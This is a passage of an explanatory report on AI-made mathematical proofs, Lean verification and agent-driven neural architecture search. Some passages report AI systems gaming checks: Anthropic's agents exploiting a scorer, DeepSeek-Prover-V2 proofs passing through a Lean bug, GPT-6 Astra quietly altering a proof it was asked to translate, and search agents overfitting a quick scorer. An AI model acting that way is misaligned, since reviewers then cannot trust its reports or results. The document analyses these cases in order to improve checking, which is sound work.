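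Shorter-term forecasts were also low. Superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, gave a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of the year. Claude gave a 0.05% chance that an effort like Alpöge's would succeed within a 40-day window and called anything above 0.5% "badly miscalibrated". It later recognized that it should have considered why someone was asking, since the proof might already exist.

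Some of these forecasts were much worse than others. Events with a 10% chance happen one time in ten, so the superforecasters may have been reasonable but unlucky. Claude's figure of one chance in 2,000 is much harder to defend. The Metaculus date was probably stale, since Mowshowitz points out that many people there don't update their predictions.

The proof quickly changed expectations. On real-money prediction markets, the odds that someone will resolve P versus NP before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50% in about a week. P versus NP, another Millennium problem, is the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Mowshowitz thinks 5% was too low but considers the jump an overreaction.

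The missed forecasts show that AI improved at mathematics faster than people expected. But we can't use them to estimate how long mathematicians would have taken without AI, because many forecasters were presumably allowing for its help.

### Whether people would have been slower

The Millennium problems give a rough measure of human speed. In the 26 years after the Clay Mathematics Institute chose them, mathematicians solved one of the seven, the Poincaré conjecture, which Grigori Perelman proved in 2002. OpenAI and Alpöge then announced solutions to two more within 73 days. People had worked on both for generations, so they were very unlikely to solve both in the same ten weeks without AI.

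Famous successes can make AI seem better at mathematics in general than it is, because we hear much less about the problems it fails to solve. OpenAI's agents tried all six Millennium problems that were open in September, and the company reported a solution to one. Google DeepMind's Aletheia, an older system, solved four open problems without human help in a study of 700 Erdős problems. An AI system can be much faster than people on the problems it solves and still make no progress on most of the others.

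AI may also have solved the problems that happened to suit it. After the Navier–Stokes proof, *Thane Ruthenis's Shortform* argued that the results so far were all counterexamples or similar constructions, which were extremely laborious to put together but used known approaches and were not enlightening. This description fits the Navier–Stokes vortex and the Jacobian counterexample well. A counterexample to the unit distance conjecture is also a construction, an arrangement of points with more unit distances than Erdős thought possible. Tireless machines should be good at this kind of work, so the pattern supports a limited version of the argument from tirelessness.

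The Riemann hypothesis does not fit the pattern, because it says that no zeros exist in certain places, and nobody can prove that by exhibiting an example. The same is true of the Landau–Siegel result. The AI safety advocate Eliezer Yudkowsky also points out that people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance, more than any other problem, as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. Before November, he says, it was reasonable to ask whether AI was solving famous problems that turned out to be easier for it. His point is strong for the Riemann proof but doesn't apply to the hundreds of results in the October release, which nobody had named in advance as a test.

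Tao had said in March that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would almost certainly need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. If he was right, Alpöge and Claude did much more than search patiently. Mathematicians can't yet tell how new the ideas are because the proof is so long and rough.

All of these results also depended on earlier human work. The Riemann proof used Stepanov's idea, and the route to Navier–Stokes through an external force goes back to Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. The 88 hours and six weeks therefore cover only the last part of a much longer effort. This doesn't diminish the AI systems' work, since human mathematicians also build on their predecessors. A fair comparison of speed would require timing people who start from the same point without AI, which nobody has done.

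The closest thing to such a race is the work of Alessandro Maria Masullo, a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford. Hours after Alpöge's announcement, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil released Masullo's own attempt to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a manuscript of more than 900 pages. Masullo had worked on it for 12 years without AI and had expected to publish in about another year, according to Business Today. He warned that the rushed draft is far from ready and could contain errors.

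Masullo's 12 years are about a hundred times as long as Alpöge's six weeks, but they cover his whole project, while the six weeks leave out the years Alpöge spent learning tools he thought he might need. After graduating in 2014, Alpöge told a Turkish broadcaster that his dream was to solve the Riemann hypothesis, and counting from then, he also took 12 years.

AI brought the result forward by perhaps a year if Masullo's proof is correct or he can repair it quickly, and possibly by decades if the proof has a serious gap.

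## Checking and understanding machine-made proofs

Mathematicians will have to read Masullo's 900-page draft to find out whether it is right. Computers checked the steps of Alpöge and Claude's far longer proof, so the Lean and Mathlib communities could certify it a day after its release, even though no one had read all of it. But a computer check covers less than many people assume, and a proof can pass it without anyone learning why the theorem is true.

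### What a Lean check guarantees

Lean has two main parts. A large one turns what a person or a model writes into a long series of elementary logical steps, and a small one, the kernel, checks those steps. Freer and Subramanian (2026), in *Lean*, describe this design as a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted proofs. The design suits AI because, if the kernel works properly, a proof it accepts is valid however unreliable the author is.

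When the kernel accepts a proof, the theorem as written in Lean follows from the axioms, which are assumed without proof. Most mathematicians readily accept Lean's three standard axioms. Authors can also add their own axioms, even false ones, or skip a step with the command "sorry". Lean can list everything a proof assumes, so these shortcuts are usually easy to spot.

The guarantee doesn't extend to whether the theorem is the one its author had in mind. Take the twin prime conjecture, that infinitely many primes p have another prime at p + 2, as 11 and 13 do. A correct formal version is:

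For every n, there is a p such that **p > n and** both p and p + 2 are prime.

Now suppose someone writes this instead:

For every n, there is a p such that, **if p > n, then** both p and p + 2 are prime.

The second version is trivially true. If n and p are whole numbers from 0 upwards, we can choose p = 0, which is never greater than n. The "if" condition is then always false, so p doesn't have to be prime. Lean would accept a one-line proof, and the proof's author could truthfully say that Lean had verified a theorem called TwinPrimeConjecture.

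The Lean community's *Did you prove it?*, a guide for people who think they have a Lean proof, warns that a statement named TheRiemannHypothesis may not express the Riemann hypothesis. An author can also redefine basic symbols so that a different statement looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. To help with this, Mathlib, the community's shared library of formal mathematics, contains maintainer-checked statements of several famous conjectures. For any other theorem, the guide advises having a Lean expert compare the formal statement with the claim.

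This makes famous conjectures the easy case. In *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, Rute (2025) started a discussion among Lean users about how far to trust such proofs. Timothy Chow pointed out there that an ordinary referee would struggle to confirm that a Lean theorem matches some lemma in a preprint. Most of the theorems in OpenAI's October release are presumably more like such a lemma than like the Riemann hypothesis.

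Lean can also have bugs. In the same discussion, Niels Voss recalled a kernel error that a developer found in May 2025 and Lean's developers have since fixed. Some published proofs by the AI system DeepSeek-Prover-V2 were invalid because they exploited a different bug, in which a failed search command silently inserted "sorry". Listing the proofs' assumptions would have exposed it. A model trained to get proofs past Lean has the same incentive to find loopholes as Anthropic's agents had with their scorer, so machine-made proofs need more careful checks than those by a person trying to be honest.

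### How mathematicians checked the Riemann proof

Alpöge's proof has 17,374,215 lines of code in 175,187 files. Eight days before he released it, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had published four questions to ask about any proof "verified in Lean". Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* goes through the answers for the Riemann proof:

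| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Is the statement the right one? | Alpöge used the definition already in Mathlib, which fits on one line and which he did not write. |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it and got the same file. |
| Does it prove exactly that statement? | A tool called comparator, from the nonprofit that develops Lean, confirmed that it does. |
| Does it exploit a flaw in Lean? | All the kernels accepted it, and it relies only on the three standard axioms. |

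Whether the formal statement is correct matters most, since more computing can't fix a wrong definition. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) described the formal statement of the hypothesis in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* well before anyone had a proof, so nobody could have changed it to fit one. HeadTopics reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, also checked whether the new theorem implies other statements known to be equivalent to the hypothesis. That check would probably have exposed a faulty definition.

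Sutherland ran much of the rest of the audit, using several proof checkers. A bug in one checker is unlikely to appear in all the others. One, nanoda, was written independently of Lean's own kernel in a different programming language, and took about 28 minutes to accept the proof. Another, con-leche, took just over three minutes. A third, lean4lean, accepted every file, though Sutherland had to rerun five of them with a higher computation limit.

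Two of the checkers the communities used, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The communities ran the checks on an inert export containing only the logical steps, so malicious code in the original files could not interfere. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* adds that two further runs with the official kernel were unfinished on 22 November, but that the kernel had already accepted each file separately.

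Sutherland put the chance that something is wrong at "approximately zero". It would be hard to find a reason to disagree, but the certificate is a little narrower than some headlines suggested. *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (unwire.hk, 2026) notes that the generalized part covers only one family of L-functions, the Dirichlet L-functions.

For comparison, Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof in 1998 that nobody can stack spheres more tightly than grocers stack oranges. Twelve referees spent four years on it and said they were 99% certain it was correct. Hales then organized a computer check, which ran from 2003 to 2014. The Riemann check took a day largely because the proof was written in Lean from the start, whereas Hales and his collaborators had to translate theirs into a form a computer could check.

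Translating proofs into formal language has also become much faster. In Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI*, the mathematician Floris van Doorn said that formalizing a one-page textbook proof took days or even weeks. In September 2026 an AI model formalized the whole proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, according to The Week's *The controversy over OpenAI's maths miracle*. So checking no longer slows mathematics much when a theorem has a trusted formal statement.

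### When the paper and the code disagree

OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof as a 166-page paper and as Lean code. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) found in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* that the two don't match, though many readers took the code as proof that the paper was right.

A small example of theirs shows how this can happen. The polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof of this, which factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 that product is −1, while the polynomial is 1. When they asked the model to write the argument in Lean, it used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without mentioning the change, and Lean accepted the result. The theorem is true and the Lean proof is valid, but the proof Astra was asked to translate is still wrong.

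In the Navier–Stokes paper, one lemma bounds the size of an equation's solution and its first m derivatives. The paper's bound uses m + 4 derivatives of the equation's input function, while the closest Lean versions use m + 5, so the Lean result is weaker. This may not affect the final theorem, since the input function is smooth and so has the extra derivative, but the Lean code doesn't prove the lemma as printed.

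The other mismatch is in the part of the proof that shows two solutions must be identical. One step limits the effect of pressure near the edge of a large region. In the paper, the limit depends on the size of the difference between the two velocities. In Lean, it also depends on how sharply that difference varies from place to place, and its proof is substantially different. Bastounis and colleagues say the two limits are hard to compare.

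The mismatches arise because the AI keeps revising its translation until Lean accepts it, and nothing rewards it for staying close to the paper. If a step in the paper is wrong, the AI has to depart from it to produce a proof that Lean accepts.

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem, the task of deciding whether any given program will ever stop, which no computer program can solve. But their claim concerns the worst cases, so we can infer little from it about how often a translation of a normal paper goes wrong. Their two concrete examples are more persuasive.

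Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Formel und Code stimmen nicht überein* reports that the team needed two weeks of detailed checking to find the discrepancy. GPT-6 Astra also identified each mismatch in a little over three minutes. That is encouraging for those who hope AI can audit other AI, but the researchers had told the model which passage to look at and what they suspected.

OpenAI confirmed the mismatch and says its models may have produced two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Anders Hansen, who led the study, thinks the Lean code reflects a solution to the problem and that the flaw is unlikely to be fatal. Mathematicians can therefore rely on the theorem, but anyone reusing a lemma from the paper should check it first or use the Lean version.

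### Yang–Mills and the Clay prizes

On 26 October OpenAI said its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematical framework of particle physics, exists as a consistent mathematical object. The proof would resolve part of another Millennium problem, which also asks for a proof that the theory has a "mass gap", meaning that its lightest particle has a mass above zero.

The proof is 1,147 pages long, and OpenAI has not released it. A committee of five physicists is deciding what to do with the proof and has said it first wants "to be convinced that it is correct". By early November the committee had published nothing that outsiders could check, so this result deserves much less confidence than the other two.

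Withholding a doubtful proof spares other mathematicians from reading 1,147 pages that might contain a fatal error, but it leaves five people to do work that hundreds could share. For two other results announced the same day, on the Kakeya conjecture and on how fast algorithms can run, OpenAI released the model's output so that experts could start checking it.

The Clay Mathematics Institute has been slower than the Lean community to accept the new proofs. On 22 November its website still listed the Riemann hypothesis as unsolved, unwire.hk reports. The institute's rules require publication, a two-year wait and general acceptance by mathematicians around the world. A Lean certificate should help a proof gain acceptance, but it can't shorten the wait.

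Lean also cannot settle whether OpenAI solved the right version of the Navier–Stokes problem. In *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, Howlett (2026) writes that the proof seems eligible for the prize only through a controversial loophole. A kernel can confirm that a proof meets the official wording, but people have to decide whether that wording captured the question they wanted answered.

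### What mathematicians want from a proof

The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* states that proofs provide understanding as well as the highest degree of certainty. When people wrote all the proofs, they usually got both, because they had to understand an argument to be certain of it. Lean can now make people certain of a proof without their understanding it.

The Navier–Stokes paper has so far provided little understanding. "The paper is not written for humans," the mathematician Javier Gómez-Serrano told NPR (*AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, 2026). He uses AI in his own research and thinks the proof could help the field after serious rewriting. Tristan Buckmaster said researchers had hoped for new tools to study complicated flows, which might improve models of turbulence and of the lift on aircraft. Knowing only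 that the equations can break down doesn't provide those tools.

On 11 September, three days after OpenAI's announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a statement criticizing "misaligned goals" between AI companies and mathematicians. James Maynard, who signed it, said the episode could have shown how well people and AI work together but became a "scrappy, messy battle" because of choices people made. OpenAI responded by setting up an advisory group of mathematicians to help review and share new results. Martin Hairer, another signatory, joined the group. The company said the group would not advise it on how fast to proceed.

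Terence Tao told CNN that the solution was like skipping from the first ten minutes of a film to the last ten, which resolves the plot but loses most of the value. He also said indiscriminate use of AI was turning mathematics into a "production quota" game of very little benefit to anyone.

Tao is right that a long list of theorems can be a poor measure of progress. Grigori Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture gave mathematicians new techniques they later used elsewhere, and a bare certificate that the conjecture was true would not have. But the film comparison works less well for someone who needs the answer, such as an engineer who wants to know whether a method is safe and may not care how the proof works.

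The Riemann proof is even harder to read than the Navier–Stokes paper. Xataka's *Han resuelto la conjetura de Riemann, uno de los mayores problemas matemáticos* reports Alpöge's estimate that the argument would fill more than 250,000 pages in ordinary language. Reading it at ten pages every working day would take about a century. The mathematician Daniel Litt called the proof "exceedingly likely to be correct" but said no human understands it yet.

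Mathematicians competing to be first have less time to make machine-made proofs readable. Buckmaster called the AI-written proof of his and Alpöge's Euler result "the most horrendous" he had seen (Tom's Hardware, *OpenAI's breakthrough solution for the elusive Navier-Stokes problem overshadowed by plagiarism controversy*, 2026). He had meant to rewrite it for clarity before he learned of OpenAI's work. *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, says that mathematicians now use Lean as a time-stamp, to claim a theorem before they have written it up in a form others can follow.

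### Shorter proofs and AI explanations

A proof that is unreadable at first can be made readable later. The best recent example is the proof, from OpenAI's October release, that Landau–Siegel zeros don't exist. Within two weeks, Tao had written about a version by the Oxford mathematician Ben Green, calling it "particularly elegant". Green developed it in conversations with GPT-6 Astra and claims no human originality for it. Others then used Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 to simplify Green's version further.

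Kevin Barreto says his three-page version of the proof is short because he wanted to use more elementary methods, not because he was trying to save pages. Elementary methods are easier for other people to learn and reuse. According to Quanta Magazine, a new kind of competition is emerging, in which mathematicians race to find the simplest proof instead of the first.

Bryce Kerr, who produced another version, generally doesn't read AI papers directly. He asks an AI for the main ideas, tries to fill in the details himself, and goes back with questions when he gets stuck, as he might with a human author. Unlike a human author, the AI is available at any hour, so its tirelessness helps people understand mathematics as well as produce it.

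Like the Navier–Stokes paper, an AI explanation of a Lean proof is a translation, and Lean can't check whether it matches the original. Kerr's habit of working out the details himself protects him from errors in the translation, but it takes time.

It's also unclear whether the Riemann proof will be shortened in the same way. An argument that fits on three pages must rest on a fairly short idea, and the Riemann proof may not. Alpöge wants to simplify it, and Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo had posted a draft explanation of its methods by 22 November. Sutherland expects mathematicians to study the proof for years, according to Mint.

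In the meantime, mathematicians can use the theorem without understanding any of Alpöge's proof. Hundreds of earlier results that assumed the Riemann hypothesis now hold unconditionally. But mathematicians must read the theorem's statement carefully, because a result that assumed the generalized hypothesis for L-functions outside the Dirichlet family still depends on an unproved assumption.

### Whether human reading limits the pace

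AI systems can build on a theorem before people have read it. OpenAI's agents used the new Euler solution in their work on Navier–Stokes before anyone outside the company had seen it. If "faster" means more proved theorems per year, human reading is therefore no longer a firm limit.

Human checking still slows things down wherever Lean can't help, such as deciding whether a formal statement means what it should. Suppose an expert needs one day to check the main statement of a paper and 40 days to read the full proof. For the 722 manuscripts in the October release, checking the statements would take about three years of one expert's working time, and reading the proofs would take about 115. If every proof were in Lean, experts could skip most of the reading, but they would still need the three years to check the statements. The one-day and 40-day figures are invented, but the real saving is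 probably also large.

People also still choose most of the problems, and they probably choose better when they understand the latest results, even if they don't follow every step. Alpöge set the direction of the Riemann work. HeadTopics reports that Claude proposed important ideas for combining existing methods, and that Alpöge admits he doesn't fully understand some of the proof's methods, which are outside his specialty. But if mathematicians stop being able to follow new work at all, they will probably get worse at directing the machines, which are not yet good at directing themselves.

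Human mathematics can therefore advance only as fast as people can read, while human reading limits machine mathematics only to the extent that machines depend on people for direction. Tao and many of the Fields medallists see human understanding as much of the point of mathematics. By that standard, mathematics has sped up far less in 2026 than one would guess from the number of new theorems, although understanding can sometimes catch up within weeks, as the three-page Landau–Siegel proof shows.

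## How machines search for new model architectures

To learn whether one architecture works better than another, somebody has to train both networks and compare their scores, because no computer can check a new architecture the way Lean checks a proof. The scores vary a little by chance, and an architecture that wins when the networks are small may lose when they are large.

An automated design system has three parts:

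- The **search space** is the set of architectures the system can propose.
- The **search method** decides which of them to try next.
- The **scorer** trains each candidate, usually a small version for a short time, and measures how well it does.

People set up all three, and a well-chosen search space can make a system look cleverer than it is. If one candidate in a hundred is about as good as anyone could hope for, drawing 300 at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. A clever search method can then do little more than save time.

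### Early searches

Neural architecture search began with methods that needed a great deal of computing. In 2016 Barret Zoph and Quoc Le at Google built a controller, a neural network that wrote out descriptions of other networks one choice at a time. Their software trained each network and used its accuracy as a reward for reinforcement learning, which made the controller more likely to repeat choices that had led to accurate networks. The method worked, but designing one small image classifier required training more than ten thousand networks on hundreds of graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing).

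Later methods reduce the computation needed by sharing weights between candidate architectures. They train one large network that contains every candidate as a part, then score each candidate with weights from that network instead of training it from scratch. But the shared weights suit some candidates better than others, so the ranking can be wrong.

Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, tested how much search methods contributed to the results. They picked candidate architectures at random and stopped training the weak ones early. On two standard benchmarks, one for predicting text and one for classifying images, their method did at least as well as ENAS, a leading method in which candidates share weights. Random search with shared weights did even better.

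Random search has no insight, so if it matches a sophisticated method, most of the credit for the good results belongs to the people who defined the search space. Such a match is evidence against the idea that these early systems were doing the designing. Tirelessness would still help, since random search also benefits from extra hours.

In 2020 another Google team tried to do without human-designed building blocks. Their system, AutoML-Zero, searched for whole learning algorithms made only of basic mathematical operations, such as adding numbers and multiplying matrices. It began with empty programs, copied the better ones with random changes and tested the copies on small image problems. It eventually rediscovered simple neural networks and gradient descent, the standard way of training them. That is impressive given how little it started with, but people had known these ideas for decades.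 Nearly all the possible programs do nothing useful, so most of the computing is wasted.

A narrow search space contains mostly good candidates because people chose them, but it offers fewer new ideas than a wide space, where very few candidates work. Language models ease this trade-off because they were trained on the research literature. They can write any code, but much of what they write resembles something that works.

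*Language Modeling by Language Models* (Cheng, 2025) describes Genesys, a search of this kind that produced 1,162 new designs. The best beat known models such as GPT-2 and Mamba2 on six of nine common benchmarks. A model would win at least six of nine by luck about a quarter of the time against a single rival of equal quality, so this is evidence of a competitive design more than a superior one. *Agentic Discovery of Neural Architectures* (Pepe, 2026) makes the stronger claim that agents can find architectures that match or surpass hand-designed ones.

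### How ASI-Arch works

Several of the new systems work on **linear attention**. A standard Transformer compares each token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples that part of the work. Linear attention keeps a fixed-size memory and updates it once per token, so the work only doubles. The memory can't hold everything, so designers have to decide what it should keep, correct and forget.

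DeltaNet, a human design, corrects its memory with this rule:

S_new = S + β(v − Sk)kᵀ

S is the memory, a grid of numbers. The key k works like a label, v is the value to store under that label, and β sets the size of the correction. The memory currently returns Sk for that key. If k has length 1, Sk is 3, v is 5 and β is 0.5, the updated memory returns 4.

ASI-Arch, the subject of Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*, starts with DeltaNet's code and rewrites it. It divides the work among language models with different roles:

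1. A planner reads the code and the results of earlier experiments, then writes a new version and a reason for it.
2. A checker looks for faults in the code, while another model compares the idea with earlier ones to weed out duplicates.
3. A trainer runs the experiment and repairs the code if it crashes.
4. An analyst studies the results and records what the next planner can learn from them. It also looks up the most relevant entries in a library of ideas from human papers.

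ASI-Arch scores each candidate by averaging three parts. Two measure how well the network predicts its training text and how well it does on benchmarks. The third is a language model's rating of the design from 1 to 10, on a scale that puts DeltaNet at 5 and Gated DeltaNet, its human-made successor, at 10. ASI-Arch rejects any design whose training error is more than 10% below DeltaNet's, because such a network can probably access the words it should be predicting. The rule is sensible, but it would also reject a real breakthrough of that size.

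Training 1,773 large networks would have cost far too much, so Xu and colleagues tested most designs only as small networks, which have fewer parameters (adjustable numbers).

| Test | Parameters | Training text | Designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20 million | 1 billion tokens | 1,773 tried, 1,350 passed |
| Second | 340 million | 1 billion tokens | about 150 tried, 105 selected |
| Final | 1.3 billion | 15 billion tokens | 5 tried |

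The project used about 20,000 GPU-hours, which would cost about $60,000 at $3 per GPU-hour. A person who tried one design every working day would need about seven years to try 1,773, though a good researcher would presumably skip most of them.

In the final test, the best design averaged 0.97 points higher than DeltaNet across 16 benchmarks. Mamba2, a well-known human design, scored 0.34 points higher than DeltaNet.

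### How much ASI-Arch's gain is worth

In the final test, every network trained on the same amount of text but not with the same amount of computing. All five finalists train 18% to 32% more slowly than DeltaNet and need 42% to 99% more memory. In the time a finalist takes to train on 15 billion tokens, DeltaNet could train on 18 to 22 billion, which would presumably raise its score. This is a serious weakness because linear attention is meant to save computing. Xu and colleagues leave efficiency improvements to future work, so the gap may narrow.

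Luck also affected which designs did well in the first test, which used only 500 questions from each of seven benchmarks. At around 37% accuracy, the choice of questions alone gives the average score a standard error of about 0.8 points. One design, HyenaMAFR, beat Gated DeltaNet by 4.09 points in the first test, the widest margin of the 105, but by only 1.28 in the second. The design with the widest margin in the second test, 2.48 points, had led by just 0.43 in the first. Later tests matter because selecting the best of 1,773 noisy scores will include some lucky designs.

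All 105 selected designs beat Gated DeltaNet in the second test, by 0.27 to 2.48 points. But the designs overlap. Some are similar enough to share a name, and most use gates and convolutions, two standard components. Xu and colleagues rated 6.6% of the ideas behind the 105 designs as original. The rest came from the library of human papers (48.6%) and ASI-Arch's own experiments (44.8%).

That last figure gives some support to the argument that tirelessness helps, because a system gains more experience from experiments the longer it works. The figure was only 37.7% for the designs that were not selected. But later designs had more experience behind them and were probably better for other reasons too, so the difference doesn't prove that experience helped.

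Xu and colleagues also compared ASI-Arch with OpenEvolve, a general program-search tool, giving each the same language model and 120 attempts. ASI-Arch produced a usable design in 37.4% of attempts and OpenEvolve in 8.3%. OpenEvolve's best design was 2.0 percentage points more accurate than DeltaNet, compared with 2.95 for ASI-Arch's. OpenEvolve thus achieved about two-thirds of ASI-Arch's gain with far fewer usable designs, which suggests that some improvements to DeltaNet are fairly easy to find. Given Li and Talwalkar's result, a comparison with purely random changes would also be useful.

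ASI-Arch applied the lessons it learned from DeltaNet to three other architectures. The average score rose by 2.05 points for GLA, but only 0.35 for Mamba2 and 0.14 for HGRN2. GLA had started about two points behind the other two, so the lessons may mostly have helped it catch up.

Only Xu and colleagues have repeated the search. They ran it twice more with a different language model, for 120 results each time, and the best scores rose in a similar way. These reruns show that the search procedure works more than once, but they didn't retest the five finalists. *ASI-Evolve* (2026) reports the same 1,773 rounds and 105 designs, so it apparently describes the same run rather than a replication.

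The claims have become more modest over time. The paper's original title was *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery*, after the program that beat the world's best Go players. Xu's project page, *ASI-Arch*, lists 106 designs and the "first scaling law for automated scientific breakthroughs", but the abstract of the current version gives the number of designs as 105 and doesn't mention a law. AI Central reports that COLM 2026, a conference on language models, accepted the paper.

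### A search with equal computing

*Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (Liu, An and colleagues, 2026) describes an October 2026 search in which 16 agents tried to improve Gated DeltaNet-2 (GDN2), a human design from the same year. To account for differences in computing needs, every architecture got the same total amount of computing, so those that needed more per token trained on less text. Each candidate's training step also had to take less than 1.2 times as long as GDN2's.

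All the agents ran GPT-6 Astra, but each started with a different scientific background in its instructions, such as Bayesian filtering or dynamical systems. Each kept private notes, and all could read a shared record of proposals and results. After every agent had had one turn, the system decided who should go next by a score, which in simplified form is

score = average recent reward + c·√(ln N / n)

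where n is the number of recent turns the agent has had, N is the number for the whole team and c is a constant. An agent earns a reward when its design beats the best one so far. Successful agents therefore get more turns, but so do agents who have had few chances.

The team had 80 turns and trained 63 designs, far fewer than ASI-Arch. But if computing is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, each trial used about a hundred times as much computing as one in ASI-Arch's first test. When each trial takes that much computing, choosing the right experiment matters more than being able to run experiments all night.

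The team's best design, Context-First DeltaNet (CFDN), adds a second memory to GDN2. The new memory is a list of numbers that contributes the same information for every key, while the old memory's output still depends on the key. CFDN uses both to predict the value for a key. If the prediction is wrong, it corrects the new memory first, then fits the old one to the remaining error. For example, if the prediction is 3 and the right value is 5, the error is 2. If correcting the new memory removes half of that error, the old memory is fitted to an error of 1.

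Liu and colleagues found CFDN with networks of 150 million parameters and then trained it at 1.3 billion:

| Test at 1.3 billion parameters | Gated DeltaNet | GDN2 | CFDN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting WikiText (lower is better) | 16.27 | 16.05 | 15.74 |
| Predicting LAMBADA (lower is better) | 12.04 | 11.22 | 11.04 |
| Common-sense questions | 53.73% | 52.65% | 54.53% |
| Finding planted facts in a text | 54.99% | 66.86% | 67.29% |
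| Finding real information in a text | 33.17% | 32.52% | 33.41% |

The first two rows show perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely next words a model is choosing between.

CFDN was best in every row. Because the computing was equal, this is better evidence that machines can improve on a good human design than ASI-Arch's result. But the margins are small. On the planted-facts test, CFDN led GDN2 by about four points at 150 million parameters and by less than half a point at 1.3 billion. The gain measured during the search was much larger, at 21 points, because the scorer used a quicker version of the test. Some of what the agents were optimizing evidently applied only to that version.

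Liu and colleagues also repeated the search without parts of the team's organization. They measured the best design by its combined improvement over GDN2, on a scale where GDN2 itself is 0:

| Version of the team | Best score |
|---|---|
| Full team | 1.04 |
| Turns in a fixed order | 0.76 |
| No private notes | 0.56 |
| No scientific backgrounds | 0.54 |

Without different backgrounds, the agents found their best design on turn 22 and made no progress in the remaining 58 turns. The full team found CFDN on turn 68. Apart from the background text, the agents in both searches were the same model with the same tools. This fits the worry that copies of one model produce similar ideas, and it suggests that giving them different backgrounds is a simple, partial remedy.

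Private notes helped more than Qin and colleagues' results on memory would suggest. Their agents moved on to a new task after half an hour, while these agents kept returning to a single problem, where details of earlier attempts are more likely to be useful. But each version of the team ran only one search, so luck could explain part of the differences.

The agents used one another's failures as well as successes. An agent with a background in linear attention added the second memory, following an idea from the literature, and others refined it. One revision corrected the old memory first, which improved text prediction but made the other results worse. An agent with a background in predictive representations took this as a sign that the order was wrong and reversed it, which gave CFDN. It could do this because the system had not deleted every design with a lower score.

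### Karpathy's loop

Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch does delete them. Karpathy released it on 7 March 2026 as a 630-line Python script, Dubach writes in *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand*. After each edit, the agent trains a small language model for exactly five minutes and measures how well it predicts text it hasn't seen. The score is in bits per byte, so it doesn't depend on how a model divides text into tokens. According to Garry's List, this makes comparisons between different architectures fair.

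A single machine can do 288 five-minute runs a day. Someone who started each run by hand could do at most 96 in an eight-hour day. Working without rest therefore at least triples the number of runs, and the gain is larger in practice because few people would start a new experiment every five minutes all day.

Karpathy tried the method on nanochat, his project for training small language models. Fortune (2026) reports that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements, a success rate of about 3%. The changes also worked in combination on a model twice as deep. The time to train a model as good as OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019 fell 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80, according to gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026).

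Willison (2026) quotes Karpathy's estimate that the cost of training a GPT-2-level model has fallen about 2.5-fold a year since 2019. At that rate, an 11% saving takes about six weeks, so the agent's two days was very quick. But the trend is an easy standard for nanochat, which was already improving faster before the agent's gains. Its training time was 3.04 hours at the end of January, after improvements that came largely from another open-source project, modded-nanogpt. Further changes cut it by a third in about five weeks.

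The gains from the first round came mostly from repairs and tuning. The Bitcoin Street Journal's *Karpathy reports 11% improvement in nanochat's leaderboard time via autoresearch* (2026) mentions that the attention mechanism was missing a scaling factor and that another part of the model lacked regularization, which discourages a network from relying on extreme weights. Karpathy is an expert and had tuned the code himself, so the agent's finds are impressive. Still, a careful colleague with unlimited patience could have made the same repairs without any new theory of how networks learn.

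A second round cut the time from 1.80 hours to 1.65. Karpathy wrote on Hacker News that he had told the agent to look for inspiration in modded-nanogpt, a project whose ideas other people had developed. The agent did more tuning but also changed the architecture itself, including by adding new connections between parts of the network.

Searches like this can improve the score they optimize without making a better model overall. Liu and colleagues tested this by having a team of agents optimize only text prediction, as Karpathy's loop does. The team's best design had a perplexity of 46.4 on LAMBADA, much better than CFDN's 52.3 at the same size. But it was worse than CFDN on WikiText, on common-sense questions and at finding planted facts. The text-prediction score is an average over many thousands of words, so it hardly changes when a model gets a few crucial ones wrong.

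The five-minute limit has a similar effect because it favours changes that help early in training, which may not be the ones that help most in the end. Nanochat's leaderboard rules, hosted by Mintlify, guard against one form of this by requiring changes to work at several model depths. Karpathy's 20 changes passed that kind of test, although both models were small compared with commercial ones.

### A computer chip designed by agents

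Architect Labs, a Palo Alto start-up that sells chip design by AI agents, says its agents designed an entire general-purpose processor called Frostbite, including a new instruction set, the list of basic commands a chip can carry out. The chip exists only as a simulated design. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims* reports the company's claim that Frostbite did 4.59 times as much work per watt as an existing processor core, which the company says it can't name for legal reasons.

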